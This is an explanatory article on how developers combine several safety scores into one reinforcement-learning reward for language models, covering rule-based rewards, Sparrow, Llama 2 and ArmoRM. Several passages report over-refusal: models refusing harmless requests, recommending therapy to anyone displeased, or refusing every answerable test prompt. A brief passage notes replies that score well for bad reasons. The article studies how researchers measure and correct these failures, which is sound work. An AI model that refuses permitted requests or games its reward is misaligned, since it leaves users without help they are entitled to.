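# Safety rewards built from many scores, with weights that are fitted instead of set by hand

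## How several safety scores become one training reward

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each reply a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward replies more likely. For safety, developers tend to want separate scores for whether a reply refuses, whether it is judgmental, whether it contains harmful content, and how helpful it is. The learning algorithm takes only one number per reply, so developers have to combine these scores into one.

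The composition is the formula that combines several safety scores into one training reward, and a weight is the number that sets how much one score counts in it. Designers can set the weights by hand or fit them using an optimisation or a statistical rule. If they fit the weights, they no longer choose the size of each one, but they must make other choices, such as which examples the weighted reward should score correctly.

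### Reinforcement learning and the reward model

Classical reinforcement learning deals with long chains of actions, such as the pushes that keep a pole upright on a moving cart. Language models need much less of it, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook. A prompt comes from a fixed dataset, the model writes one complete reply, and a single reward arrives for the whole of it. Training then looks for a model $\pi$ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

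$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply and $r$ the reward. The second term, the KL penalty, grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty like this, training tends to produce replies that score well for bad reasons, such as long, confident answers that are no more useful than short ones.

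Nobody can write a program that measures how good a reply is, so developers train a second model to do the scoring. This reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs one number instead of a next word. Its training data are comparisons: a person reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, the standard account of such choices, ties the scores to the probability that a person picks reply $y_c$ over reply $y_r$:

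$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88 percent. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the reply the person actually chose:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss over all comparisons. A pair adds about 0.13 to the total loss if the chosen reply leads by 2 points and about 2.13 if it trails by 2 points, so pairs in the wrong order dominate the total.

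Only differences between scores enter the formula. Adding 5 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, shifts the scores before reinforcement learning starts so that human-written demonstrations average zero. The arbitrary zero point is a minor issue with one reward model, but combining two is harder because their scores can have different scales. In a plain sum, the score with the wider spread then decides most comparisons.

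### Why safety takes more than one score

An assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but, as *Constitutional AI* (2022) points out, completely useless. In *BeaverTails* (2023), Ji, Liu and colleagues give the opposite example of a detailed, accurate answer to a user who asks how to synthesise methamphetamine, which would be helpful but extremely harmful. They therefore had crowdworkers rank replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Both judgments were still difficult, and the crowdworkers agreed with each other on only about 62 percent of the helpfulness comparisons and 61 percent of the harmlessness ones.

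A model can also fail by over-refusing, which means refusing a request that it should answer under the written policy, the document that sets out which requests are unsafe and how to respond to them. Lambert's example from 2023 is a user who asked how to kill a Linux process and got a lecture about harming "any other living being". Such replies have since become rarer. Lambert attributes them to system prompts and the developers' data guidelines as well as to training.

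Refusals also differ in style. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* distinguishes between hard and soft refusals. A hard refusal contains a brief apology and a statement of inability, with no moralising. A soft refusal, which suits requests about self-harm, acknowledges the user's emotional state before declining. A reply that calls the user's request reprehensible is a bad refusal, but a single harm score cannot distinguish it from a good one because both are safe and correctly refuse.

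Two laboratories tried to train a single reward model to learn all this from comparisons, and both reported problems. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that early models recommended therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers attributed this to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly fixed it by adding helpfulness prompts. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, by Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), reports that their first model trained on human safety comparisons refused every request in the test set that it should have answered, because the comparisons contained too few examples of a refusal ranked low. After they corrected the data, human evaluators found no disallowed content in the model's replies, but it still answered only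 84.7 percent of the requests it should have answered. A model trained with no safety data answered 98.1 percent of them, and 93.6 percent of its replies were free of disallowed content.

In both cases, the balance between safety and helpfulness was implicit in the mix of training data, so nobody could read its value or adjust it. Combining scores with explicit weights at least lets a designer see the balance.

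*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) shows how lopsided reward models can become when they are trained for a single aim. It tested models trained only on harmlessness comparisons on XSTest, a public set of prompts meant to catch over-refusal. They picked the right reply in 98.7 percent of cases where refusal was right, but in only 5.8 percent of cases where answering was right. Guessing would have scored 50 percent. A training reward based on such a score alone would favor refusals even where answering was right.

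### The weighted sum

The simplest composition, and the most common starting point, is a weighted sum of $k$ scores for the same reply:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_k r_k$$

Suppose there are only two scores, helpfulness and harmlessness, each between 0 and 1. Helpfulness has a weight of 1, and harmlessness has a weight of $w$. A user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and under the written policy the model should answer.

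| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | R when w = 1 | R when w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.1 |

With $w=1$, the full answer gets the higher reward, and training makes such answers more common. With $w=3$, the refusal gets the higher reward, and the same algorithm, run on the same replies and scores, produces a model that refuses too often. The order flips at $w=2$, where both replies get a reward of 2.1.

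The second request asks for bomb-making instructions. The full answer scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, and the refusal again scores 0.1 and 1.0. The refusal should win, and it does for any $w$ above 0.8. Any weight between 0.8 and 2 therefore ranks the responses to both requests correctly, so a designer who picks 1.5 has no particular reason to change it.

Suppose the written policy forbids answering a third request, but the harm score reflects only part of the problem and gives the full answer 0.7, with everything else as before. The refusal now ranks higher only if $w$ is above roughly 2.7, but the earlier pairs require $w$ to be below 2. No choice of $w$, by hand or by any algorithm, will rank all three pairs correctly. The designer has to improve the harm score, add another score, let the weights vary with the prompt, or accept one error.

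The overall size of the weights also matters. Multiplying both weights by ten leaves every ranking unchanged, but it makes the reward ten times larger relative to the KL penalty, so the trained model moves further from its starting point.

### What a fit needs

To fit the weights, one needs a target, a rule for moving the weights toward it, and data. In the cleaning-product and bomb examples the target was a pair of rankings, and the "rule" was a little algebra. With thousands of pairs and twenty scores, a loss does the same work. The Bradley-Terry loss serves directly if $R$ takes the place of the reward model's score, since the lead of the chosen reply is then

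$$R(x,y_c)-R(x,y_r)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\big(r_i(x,y_c)-r_i(x,y_r)\big)$$

The scores have already been computed, so only the $k$ weights have to be fitted. This is ordinary logistic regression on score differences, which takes much less compute than training a reward model.

The weights can be fitted to rankings that someone has derived from a policy, or to preferences that people expressed between replies. The target can also be a limit, such as keeping average harm below some level. An update rule then replaces the loss, raising the weight on harm while the model exceeds the limit and lowering it afterwards. If the target is a statistic of the scores themselves, such as how widely each one varies, a formula gives the weights directly, without minimising a loss.

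The data need checking as much as the loss does. If the dataset held only the bomb request, every $w$ above 0.8 would rank its responses correctly, and the Bradley-Terry loss would keep falling as $w$ grew. The fit would not show that the model starts refusing questions about bleach once $w$ passes 2. Mu and colleagues found the same problem in their human comparisons, where it affected the reward model instead of the weights. The remedy in both cases is to include low-ranked refusals in the data.

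### How designers set compositions before fitting

Sparrow, a dialogue model that DeepMind presented in 2022, was already trained on a reward that combined many scores. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". They asked people to talk the model into breaking a given rule and then to judge whether it had. They used about 14,600 of these conversations to train a rule model that estimates the probability that a reply violates each rule. A separate preference model scored how much people liked a reply. The reward for reinforcement learning was the preference score plus the plain average of the rule scores, minus a small penalty for each token and a large one for bad formatting.

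A plain average gives a rule against threats the same weight as a rule against repetition. Mu and colleagues note that Sparrow's reward, unlike their own, was not fitted to check that it ranked replies correctly. Sparrow's weights were not set entirely by hand, however. Glaese and colleagues first rescaled the preference and rule scores, which had different ranges, by their running mean and standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation partly determined how much each score influenced the reward.

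Sparrow also used a second formula to pick the best of several finished replies. It included the geometric mean of the rule scores, which is the $n$-th root of their product for $n$ rules. A geometric mean penalizes a single likely violation more than an ordinary average does. If a reply almost certainly breaks one rule (probability of compliance 0.01) and certainly follows the other 22, the geometric mean drops to 0.82, while the average drops to 0.96. The form of the formula has to be chosen separately, because fitting the weights of a sum doesn't change it.

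When Glaese and colleagues trained on preference alone, people liked the replies much more but could also get the model to break rules more often. Adding the separate rule score reduced violations. The final system broke the targeted rule in 8 percent of adversarial conversations, and it improved little or not at all on several rules for which the team had collected less data, including those on stereotypes and medical advice.

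OpenAI replaced most of the human rule-judging with a language model when it trained GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 itself used a human-written rubric to sort each reply into one of four classes: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style (such as evasive or rambling), disallowed content, or a safe answer. Training rewarded refusals of harmful prompts and answers to prompts known to be safe. An early version refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, while the later one warned about smoking and then listed places. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82 percent less often than GPT-3.5, but several changes besides this classification contributed to that reduction.

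The GPT-4 report lists "computing optimal RBRM weights" (RBRM stands for rule-based reward model) among the improvements but doesn't describe the computation. OpenAI later wrote that it had used rule-based rewards since the GPT-4 launch. So by early 2023, a year before it published a method, OpenAI was probably already fitting the weights in some way instead of setting them all by hand.

Meta's chat models took another route. *Llama 2* (2023) describes two separate reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, on the argument that a single model would struggle to do well on both. The composition was not a sum but a switch:

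$$R=\begin{cases} r_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt carries a safety tag or } r_{\text{safety}}<0.15\\ r_{\text{helpful}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The switch gives one score a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0, depending on the prompt's tag or the threshold. The designers chose a threshold of 0.15 using a test set, where it caught 55 percent of unsafe replies and 89 percent of the replies it flagged were unsafe. It missed the other 45 percent of unsafe replies, so the method relied heavily on the tags. Another drawback is that helpfulness doesn't affect the reward on tagged prompts, so a curt refusal and a thoughtful safe answer get different rewards only if the safety model scores them differently.

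Tanwar and Atanasova have since tested Meta's argument for two models more directly. They trained 54 reward models, some on helpfulness comparisons, some on harmlessness comparisons, and some on both. The mixed models kept up with the specialists, which were trained on only one kind, on routine helpfulness tasks and simple refusals, but did much worse than the harmlessness models on trickier refusals. The mixed models got right 62 percent of the harmlessness items that at least one of the two specialists got right, and 57 percent of the equivalent helpfulness items. This is a harsh comparison because when two specialists disagree about which of two replies is better, one of them must be right, so the pair gets credit for every disagreement. The models were also small, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. The result supports keeping the scores separate, but doesn't show how much a laboratory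 would lose by merging them in a large reward model.

Separate safety scores have to be combined into one reward, and there are four main ways to fit the weights. Rule-based rewards fit them so that example replies are ranked as a written policy requires. Gating networks are small networks that read the prompt and output the weights to use for it, and they learn from human preferences. Constrained methods set a limit on harm, as measured by a cost model, and adjust a multiplier on harm during training until the model meets the limit. Statistical methods compute the weights from properties of the scores, such as their spread. The argument against fitting is that combining the scores by hand, or having one capable judge model make the whole judgment, gives a reward that is easier to understand and may work just as well.

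## Fitting weights to rankings derived from a written policy

A written policy implies rankings of replies even if it doesn't state them. If the policy requires a model to decline malware requests briefly and without a lecture, a short apology and refusal should rank above a refusal that scolds the user, and both should rank above working malware. Mu and colleagues fit the weights of a safety reward to rankings like these. In their method, rule-based rewards (RBR), a language model checks each reply against a list of simple statements. The method then adds a weighted sum of the results to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

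OpenAI wanted this partly because human annotators' labels go out of date when the policy changes. Lilian Weng, then head of safety systems at OpenAI, says in VentureBeat's *AI models rank their own safety in OpenAI's new alignment research* that the company spent so long discussing the nuances of a policy that the policy might have changed by the end. Annotators also fill gaps in their instructions with their own judgment. Some of OpenAI's annotators, ranking replies to users who talked about self-harm, preferred replies with the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no use to someone in another country. Closing such gaps requires narrower instructions, and Weng argues that these end up being the same rules that OpenAI gives to a model.

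### From the policy to yes-or-no questions

The written policy has two parts. A content policy sorts requests into categories, and a behavior policy assigns each category a response type: hard refusal, soft refusal or comply. Mu and colleagues used a simplified policy that covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Under this policy, the model should give a hard refusal to a user who asks for a malware program and a soft refusal to a user who expresses a wish to die. Each area also includes requests that sound dangerous but that the model should answer, such as a request to summarize a news article about a crime or to write a story in which the main character dies by suicide.

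A developer could give a language model the whole policy and ask it to rate each reply from 1 to 7. Mu and colleagues observed that language models are less accurate at this than at narrow questions, such as whether a reply contains an apology. They therefore broke the policy down into 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a reply. The response type determines how each proposition counts, as these five examples show:

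| Proposition | Hard refusal | Soft refusal | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a short apology | Required | Not used | Weight only |
| Encourages the user to seek professional help | Undesired | Required | Weight only |
| Answers the request completely | Unacceptable | Not used | Desired |
| Judges the user or the request | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Weight only |
| Contains disallowed content | Disallowed | Disallowed | Disallowed |

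"Weight only" means the designers did not mark the proposition as good or bad for that response type, but the fit still gives it a weight. This applies to eight of the 13 propositions for requests the model should answer. For example, an apology in an answer to a harmless question gets whatever weight, positive or negative, helps reproduce the rankings.

A second language model, the grader, judges the propositions. It reads the conversation, a description of the policy and a few worked examples, and may answer only yes or no. The probability it assigns to "yes" becomes the proposition's score. The grader was a helpful-only model, meaning one fine-tuned without safety data, because such a model identified disallowed content more precisely. The researchers labelled 518 replies by hand and rewrote the grader's instructions until its answers mostly matched the labels. The largest grader agreed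 with the labels about 94 percent of the time. The method used no other human-labelled safety data.

### Five classes on top of the propositions

Each reply also gets five scores that summarise the propositions. These are the probabilities that the reply is ideal, acceptable but imperfect in style, unacceptable, illogical, or disallowed for forbidden content. The method multiplies the probabilities of the propositions that define each class, then rescales the five products to add up to 1.

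Multiplication matters here because a plain weighted sum lets one good quality make up for the lack of another. Suppose an ideal hard refusal had to meet three conditions: an apology, a statement of inability, and nothing else. If the grader gives each condition a probability of 0.95, the product is 0.86. If the reply continues with a lecture and the third probability drops to 0.1, the product falls to 0.09, but the average falls only to 0.67. The class scores therefore let a reward that is linear in its features respond to whether several conditions hold together.

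In this method, a feature is any number computed from a prompt and a reply. Hard refusals have 20 features, made up of 15 proposition features and five class features. Soft refusals have 23 features and comply requests have 18. Because the features differ by response type, the method needs the type before it can score a reply.

An automatic classifier assigned a response type to each training prompt. Human labellers agreed with it on 96 percent of the prompts it marked for soft refusal, 90 percent of those for hard refusal, and 85 percent of those for answering. A wrong label can reverse the reward, so that the model is rewarded more for answering a request that a person would have marked for refusal. Changing the weights cannot correct this, because the target ranking for that prompt is wrong.

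### Four replies with a known order

Fitting the weights requires replies whose correct ranking is known. Mu and colleagues had a helpful-only model write replies with specified traits, instead of collecting replies and asking people to rank them. For a prompt that calls for a hard refusal, the model might write one perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults (such as a judgmental tone or an illogical change of subject), and one reply with the disallowed content. Because the traits are known in advance, the ranking follows from the policy.

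Language models do not always produce the faults they are asked for, so the graders, a moderation model and other automatic filters check each reply. If the intended traits are missing, the system generates another. The dataset has four replies for each of about 6,700 prompts, or roughly 27,000 in total. The model being trained also learns to imitate the ideal replies before reinforcement learning starts.

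This procedure lets designers generate as many low-ranked refusals as they need, which OpenAI's first set of human comparisons lacked. However, it also makes the fit look somewhat better than it is. The graders that check the synthetic replies also produce the features for the fit, so replies that the graders misgrade are likely to be dropped from the dataset. The trained model's own replies aren't filtered this way.

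### The sum and the hinge loss

The total reward for a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y)=R_{\text{rm}}(x,y)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from the helpful-only reward model, $\phi_i$ is the $i$-th feature and $w_i$ is its weight. The reward model does not change during the fit, and its own weight stays at 1, so the other weights are measured in its units.

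The rules can discourage refusals of harmless questions, but they are little help in judging whether one answer is better written than another. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that explicit rules are less suited to subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay. The reward model, the other part of the sum, still scores subjective qualities.

To fit the weights, the method minimizes a hinge loss over pairs of replies to the same prompt, where the policy ranks $y_a$ above $y_b$:

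$$\mathcal{L}(w)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y_a,y_b)\in D}\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b)-R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of pairs. The 1 inside the bracket is the margin, the lead the better reply needs for the pair to add nothing to the loss. If the better reply leads by 0.4, the pair adds 0.6. If it trails by 1.2, the pair adds 2.2. If it leads by 1 or more, the pair adds nothing.

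Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, the hinge loss stops favoring larger weights once every pair reaches the required margin. Mu and colleagues also applied weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero, and chose the strongest setting that did not increase errors on test data. Together, the hinge loss and weight decay keep the weights close to the smallest values that still reproduce the rankings. The aim, according to OpenAI's announcement of the method, is to enforce the safety preferences without changing the final reward more than necessary, so that the reward model can still guide qualities such as writing style.

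### A fit worked by hand

Suppose a user asks for malware. The helpful-only reward model gives an ideal refusal 0.2 and a reply with the program 1.4, because it has learned to value help and has never seen a reason to withhold it. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the grader is certain about both replies and that only two class features matter. The refusal then has a total reward of $0.2+w_{\text{ideal}}$, the disallowed reply has $1.4+w_{\text{disallowed}}$, and the pair adds nothing to the loss if

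$$0.2+w_{\text{ideal}}\;\ge\;1.4+w_{\text{disallowed}}+1$$

$$w_{\text{ideal}}-w_{\text{disallowed}}\;\ge\;2.2$$

Weights of 1.1 and −1.1 would be enough. Their difference of 2.2 offsets the 1.2 by which the reward model scores the wrong reply higher and leaves the margin of 1.

Now suppose that OpenAI trains a new reward model with the same preferences but twice the scale. It gives the refusal 0.4 and the program 2.8. The written policy hasn't changed, and neither have the replies or the grader's judgments, but the required difference is now 3.4:

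| | Original reward model | Doubled scale |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the ideal refusal | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Score for the disallowed reply | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Required difference between the weights | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Totals with weights fixed at 1 and −1 | 1.2 and 0.4 | 1.4 and 1.8 |

In the last row, the designer sets the weights to 1 and −1 and never adjusts them. The refusal scores higher than the malware with the original reward model, though by less than the margin, but the malware scores higher with the new one. A written policy can rank a refusal above malware, but it has no units for how much higher the refusal should score. Fitting the weights sets that scale for one particular reward model, so the developer has to fit them again if the reward model changes.

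The number of ranks also affects how far apart the weights must be. Suppose the ranking includes a refusal that scolds the user, which the original reward model scores at 0.9. For the ideal refusal to beat it by 1, the weight for ideal replies must exceed the weight for unacceptable ones by 1.7. For the scolding refusal to beat the malware by 1, the weight for unacceptable replies must exceed the weight for disallowed ones by 1.5. The weights for ideal and disallowed replies now have to differ by 3.2 instead of 2.2, because each of the two steps in the ranking needs its own margin.

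The weights also have to be larger when the grader is uncertain. In the first pair, for example, the grader might give the refusal a 0.9 probability of being ideal and a 0.05 probability of being disallowed, and the reverse for the malware. If the weights are $v$ and $-v$, the rules then separate the replies by $1.7v$ instead of $2v$, so $v$ has to be about 1.3, and the required difference between the weights rises from 2.2 to about 2.6. A real fit has thousands of such requirements and only about twenty weights, so the optimisation minimises the average shortfall instead of meeting every requirement.

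OpenAI seems to have had this purpose in mind from the start. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, it computed the weights of the earlier rule-based reward models "to overcome undesired preferences of the RM" (reward model). OpenAI also rewrote some of the reward model's training data where it conflicted with the rules, so the weights were only part of the correction.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

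Mu and colleagues call the fit the inner loop. It takes 1,000 optimisation steps, which a standard laptop completes in a couple of minutes because there are only about twenty numbers to adjust. They fitted on as many prompts as they used in reinforcement learning, but found that about 300 prompts per category, with four replies each, were enough for a low error rate. OpenAI's *Safety RBR Gold Dataset and Weight Fitting Code* (2024) contains the code for this step, the 518 hand-labelled replies, and some synthetic replies with reward model scores to try it on. The code starts every weight at zero, but still lets a designer set a larger margin for chosen classes, such as ideal replies.

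In the outer loop, researchers apply the total reward to synthetic replies that the fit did not use and count how often an inferior reply outranks the ideal one. If this happens too often, they can rewrite the grader's instructions, add features or replace the weighted sum with a non-linear formula. On prompts that call for a hard refusal, the helpful-only reward model did not separate perfect refusals, bad refusals and disallowed content at all. After the fit, with the largest grader, inferior replies outranked the ideal one in 0.3 percent of comparisons for hard refusals, 0.5 percent for soft refusals and 1.5 percent for requests the model should answer.

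These checks come before any reinforcement learning, so mistakes take less work to find. When OpenAI trained on human comparisons, it discovered only after a full training run that the data encouraged refusals, and it then had to repair the data and train again. With rule-based rewards, a policy change still requires new propositions or rankings, new synthetic replies and some work on the grader, but not weeks of relabelling. However, the error rates describe only synthetic replies, and a trained model can still produce replies that the graders misjudge.

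### What the trained models did

The main experiment compares three ways of training the same kind of model. The baseline learned from helpfulness data alone. The second model also learned from human safety data. To produce this data, annotators with several months' experience of similar work collected four replies per prompt, rated them from 1 to 7 under detailed guidelines, and supplied an ideal reply. The third model learned from the synthetic demonstrations and the rule-based reward. All three went through reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm. The largest models were comparable in size to GPT-4. Results vary considerably between checkpoints, so Mu and colleagues averaged over five near the end of training.

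For the human evaluation, researchers on the team judged replies without knowing which model wrote them. The test contained 283 requests that the models should answer and 70 that called for a hard refusal. The F1 score in the last column is the harmonic mean of the two rates, $2ab/(a+b)$, which is low if either rate is low.

| Training data and reward | Replies without disallowed content | Requests answered when they should be | F1 |
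|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Rule-based rewards cut the baseline's unsafe replies by more than half and lowered the share of requests answered by about one percentage point. One prompt in the experiment was a request for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in a baseball game. The model trained with human safety data refused, while the one trained with rule-based rewards discussed the runner's skills.

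The lead over human safety data is well outside the reported error, but the lead over the helpful-only baseline is less certain, because the F1 scores differ by 1.3 points and have standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. The automatic evaluation, on a larger internal set of prompts, shows a clearer lead over the baseline, 94.4 to 92.1, with human safety data at 91.1. But that evaluation relies on the same propositions as the training reward, so the trained model may benefit from errors the two share.

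The F1 score also involves a value judgment, because it counts unsafe replies and over-refusals as equally bad. Compared with the human-data model, rule-based rewards gained 12.3 points in answered requests and lost 2.7 points in safety. A developer who considers a point of unsafe replies more than about 4.5 times as bad as a point of over-refusal would therefore prefer the human-data model. On the automatic evaluation, that threshold is only about 2 times.

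Results on public test sets show the same trade-off. The rule-based and helpful-only models each answered 99.5 percent of 198 harmless XSTest prompts, and the human-data model answered 95.5 percent. For unsafe requests, Mu and colleagues took 790 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and scored the replies with several classifiers. Judged by OpenAI's own propositions, 69.3 percent of the helpful-only model's replies were free of disallowed content, compared with 96.0 percent for the rule-based model and 99.8 percent for the human-data model. With Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, the figures were 85.7, 95.2 and 98.8 percent.

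The Llama Guard figures are more useful because Llama Guard, Meta's classifier, played no part in training. By this measure, the advantage over the helpful-only model is about 10 points instead of 27, which is still substantial. Llama Guard also flags about four times as many unsafe replies with rule-based rewards as with human safety data.

General ability hardly changed. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the rule-based model scored 74.4 percent, against 75.9 for the helpful-only model and 75.6 for the human-data model. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the three scored 38.8, 38.5 and 39.8 percent, in the same order. On two further tests, of sentence completion and word prediction, the models also differed by no more than about two points.

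### How much of the gain comes from the reward

This method trains a model on ideal demonstrations as well as on the weighted reward. Mu and colleagues tested each component without the other in medium-sized models, using about 0.5 percent of the compute of the largest ones. The complete method reached an F1 of 94.1 on the automatic evaluation, compared with 89.9 for the helpful-only baseline. The synthetic demonstrations without the rule-based reward gave 92.3, and the reward without the demonstrations gave 92.2. Each component alone produced a little over half of the gain, though these shares are rough because the standard errors were about one point.

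The reward mattered far more for the style of refusals. On prompts that called for a hard refusal, none of the replies had the ideal style after training on demonstrations alone, but 76.7 percent did when the reward was added. This would make sense if later training on helpfulness erased the style that the model had just learned by imitation, and the reward preserved it. Human safety data did even better, at 93.8 percent, so the rules were not the best way to control every detail they described.

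Dropping the helpfulness score on safety prompts, so that only the rules supplied a reward there, lowered F1 to 92.7 and slightly increased over-refusals. In another test, replacing the fitted weights with hand-set ones increased over-refusals but in some cases also improved safety.

There is a strong case that the method reduces the need for human labels. When Mu and colleagues cut the human safety data to 518 replies, the same number they had labelled for the graders, the resulting model's F1 was 81.5, below even the helpful-only baseline, and its refusals almost never had the ideal style. The comparison is approximate because different people labelled the two datasets. Rule-based rewards reduce human labour but require extra computing power, since they need thousands of synthetic replies and a large grader that runs throughout training.

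### Repairing an over-cautious reward model

The same procedure can correct a reward model that scores unsafe answers too high or one that is over-cautious, because the fit takes the reward model's scores as given. Suppose an over-cautious reward model gives a refusal of the baseball question 1.5 and a good answer 1.1. With a margin of 1, the rules must favor the answer by at least 1.4. If the reward model already scored the answer more than 1 above the refusal, that pair would need no correction.

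Mu and colleagues tested this by adding rule-based rewards to the reward model that had learned from human safety data. In the medium-sized models, the share of appropriate requests that were answered rose from 75.3 to 91.7 percent. Safety declined slightly, with the share of replies free of disallowed content falling from 99.3 to 96.2 percent. In a second test, they started with a reward model trained on outdated safety data, which also led to too many refusals. Adding the rules reduced over-refusals by about 10 points and improved safety.

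This may be the paper's most useful result for developers. Laboratories accumulate preference data under old policies and rarely want to throw all of it away. A fit that takes minutes can compensate for some of the data's bias if the new policy can be written as clear propositions and the grader judges them well.

### What OpenAI has said about using the method

When OpenAI published the method in July 2024, it wrote that it had used rule-based rewards since GPT-4's launch in March 2023, including to train GPT-4o mini, and planned to use them in future models. Weng told VentureBeat that the method had evolved greatly since the first experiments during GPT-4's development, so the published fit should not be read as a description of how GPT-4 itself was trained. In the notice for a talk planned for September 2024, OpenAI still called the method a core component of its safety stack.

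*Deliberative alignment* (20 December 2024) describes a later, different reward, which OpenAI used for its o-series, models that reason at length before they answer. These models learn the text of the safety policies and how to reason about them. During reinforcement learning, a reward model is given the relevant policy and scores their replies. One judge therefore applies the whole policy, an arrangement OpenAI had avoided in its rule-based rewards because language models were more accurate on narrow questions. The judges of late 2024 were much more capable than those in the earlier experiments, which may explain the change, although OpenAI doesn't give that reason.

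*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, August 2025) describes the safety training that OpenAI used for GPT-5. One model scores a reply's helpfulness from 0 to 1, another scores its safety on the same scale, and the reward is the product of the two scores, so there are no weights to fit. Three of the paper's seven authors, Alec Helyar, Alex Beutel and Andrea Vallone, had also worked on rule-based rewards. Yuan and colleagues cite rule-based rewards as a way to give detailed feedback on separate clauses of a policy, and say that their own reward evaluates safety and helpfulness together instead of treating safety as a separate task.

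The policy had changed along with the formula. The older experiments penalized a hard refusal for including anything beyond an apology and a statement of inability, while the GPT-5 reward favors refusals that give a reason and offer safe alternatives. OpenAI had built and used a fitted composition, but it chose a fixed formula for its next flagship model. The switch is not evidence that fitting had failed, since OpenAI could have written new propositions for the new policy and fitted new weights. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (11 December 2025) says that the safety approach for GPT-5.2 was largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

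## Fitting weights to human preferences, prompt by prompt

A fixed weight on safety has to suit every request the model receives, which can be impossible. In the earlier example, no single weight suited both the question about cleaning products and the third, forbidden request. Rule-based rewards partly avoid this problem by using different features for each of three response types. But three types are coarse, and designers have to define them in advance.

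Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, let the weights vary continuously with the prompt. They argue that safety should have a large weight on prompts that could easily trigger an unsafe reply and very little on maths problems, where helpfulness should matter most. Their reward model, ArmoRM, gets its weights from a gating network, which learns from ranked pairs of replies without labels for which prompts are dangerous.

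### Nineteen scores from one frozen model

The first of ArmoRM's two training stages produces the scores. Wang and colleagues start from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model that had already learned from comparisons, and remove its last layer. What remains, the backbone, turns a prompt and reply into a list of 4,096 numbers, $f(x,y)$. A new linear layer $W$ turns those numbers into 19 scores, and regression fits it to the ratings $r$ that raters gave:

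$$\min_{W}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|W^{\top}f(x,y)-r\big\|^2$$

The backbone stays frozen, so this is ordinary linear regression, which runs on a CPU. Ratings also contain information that is lost when they are converted to comparisons. A pair of replies rated 1 and 5 then looks the same as a pair rated 2 and 3.

Wang and colleagues take ratings from eight datasets with different scales and convert them to a range from 0 to 1. Five scores come from HelpSteer, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and five from UltraFeedback, including honesty and truthfulness. Another five concern code, and three measure overall quality. The only safety score is a yes-or-no label from BeaverTails. The gate can therefore set how much safety counts on a prompt, but it has no separate score for a judgmental tone or a missing apology, which the 21 propositions of rule-based rewards cover.

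Some scores nearly duplicate each other. Helpfulness appears twice because 200 US-based annotators rated it in HelpSteer and GPT-4 rated it in UltraFeedback, following different instructions. Wang and colleagues kept both scores.

### The gate and its loss

In the second stage, the gate takes the backbone's features for the prompt alone and computes a number $z_i(x)$ for each score. A softmax turns these numbers into weights:

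$$g_i(x)=\frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}},\qquad R(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{19}g_i(x)\,r_i'(x,y)$$

Here $r_i'$ is the $i$-th score after a correction for verbosity. The weights are never negative and always add up to 1, so a larger weight on safety means less weight on something else. The gate learns from the Bradley-Terry loss with one extra fitted number, the scale $b$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(b\,[R(x,y_c)-R(x,y_r)]\big)$$

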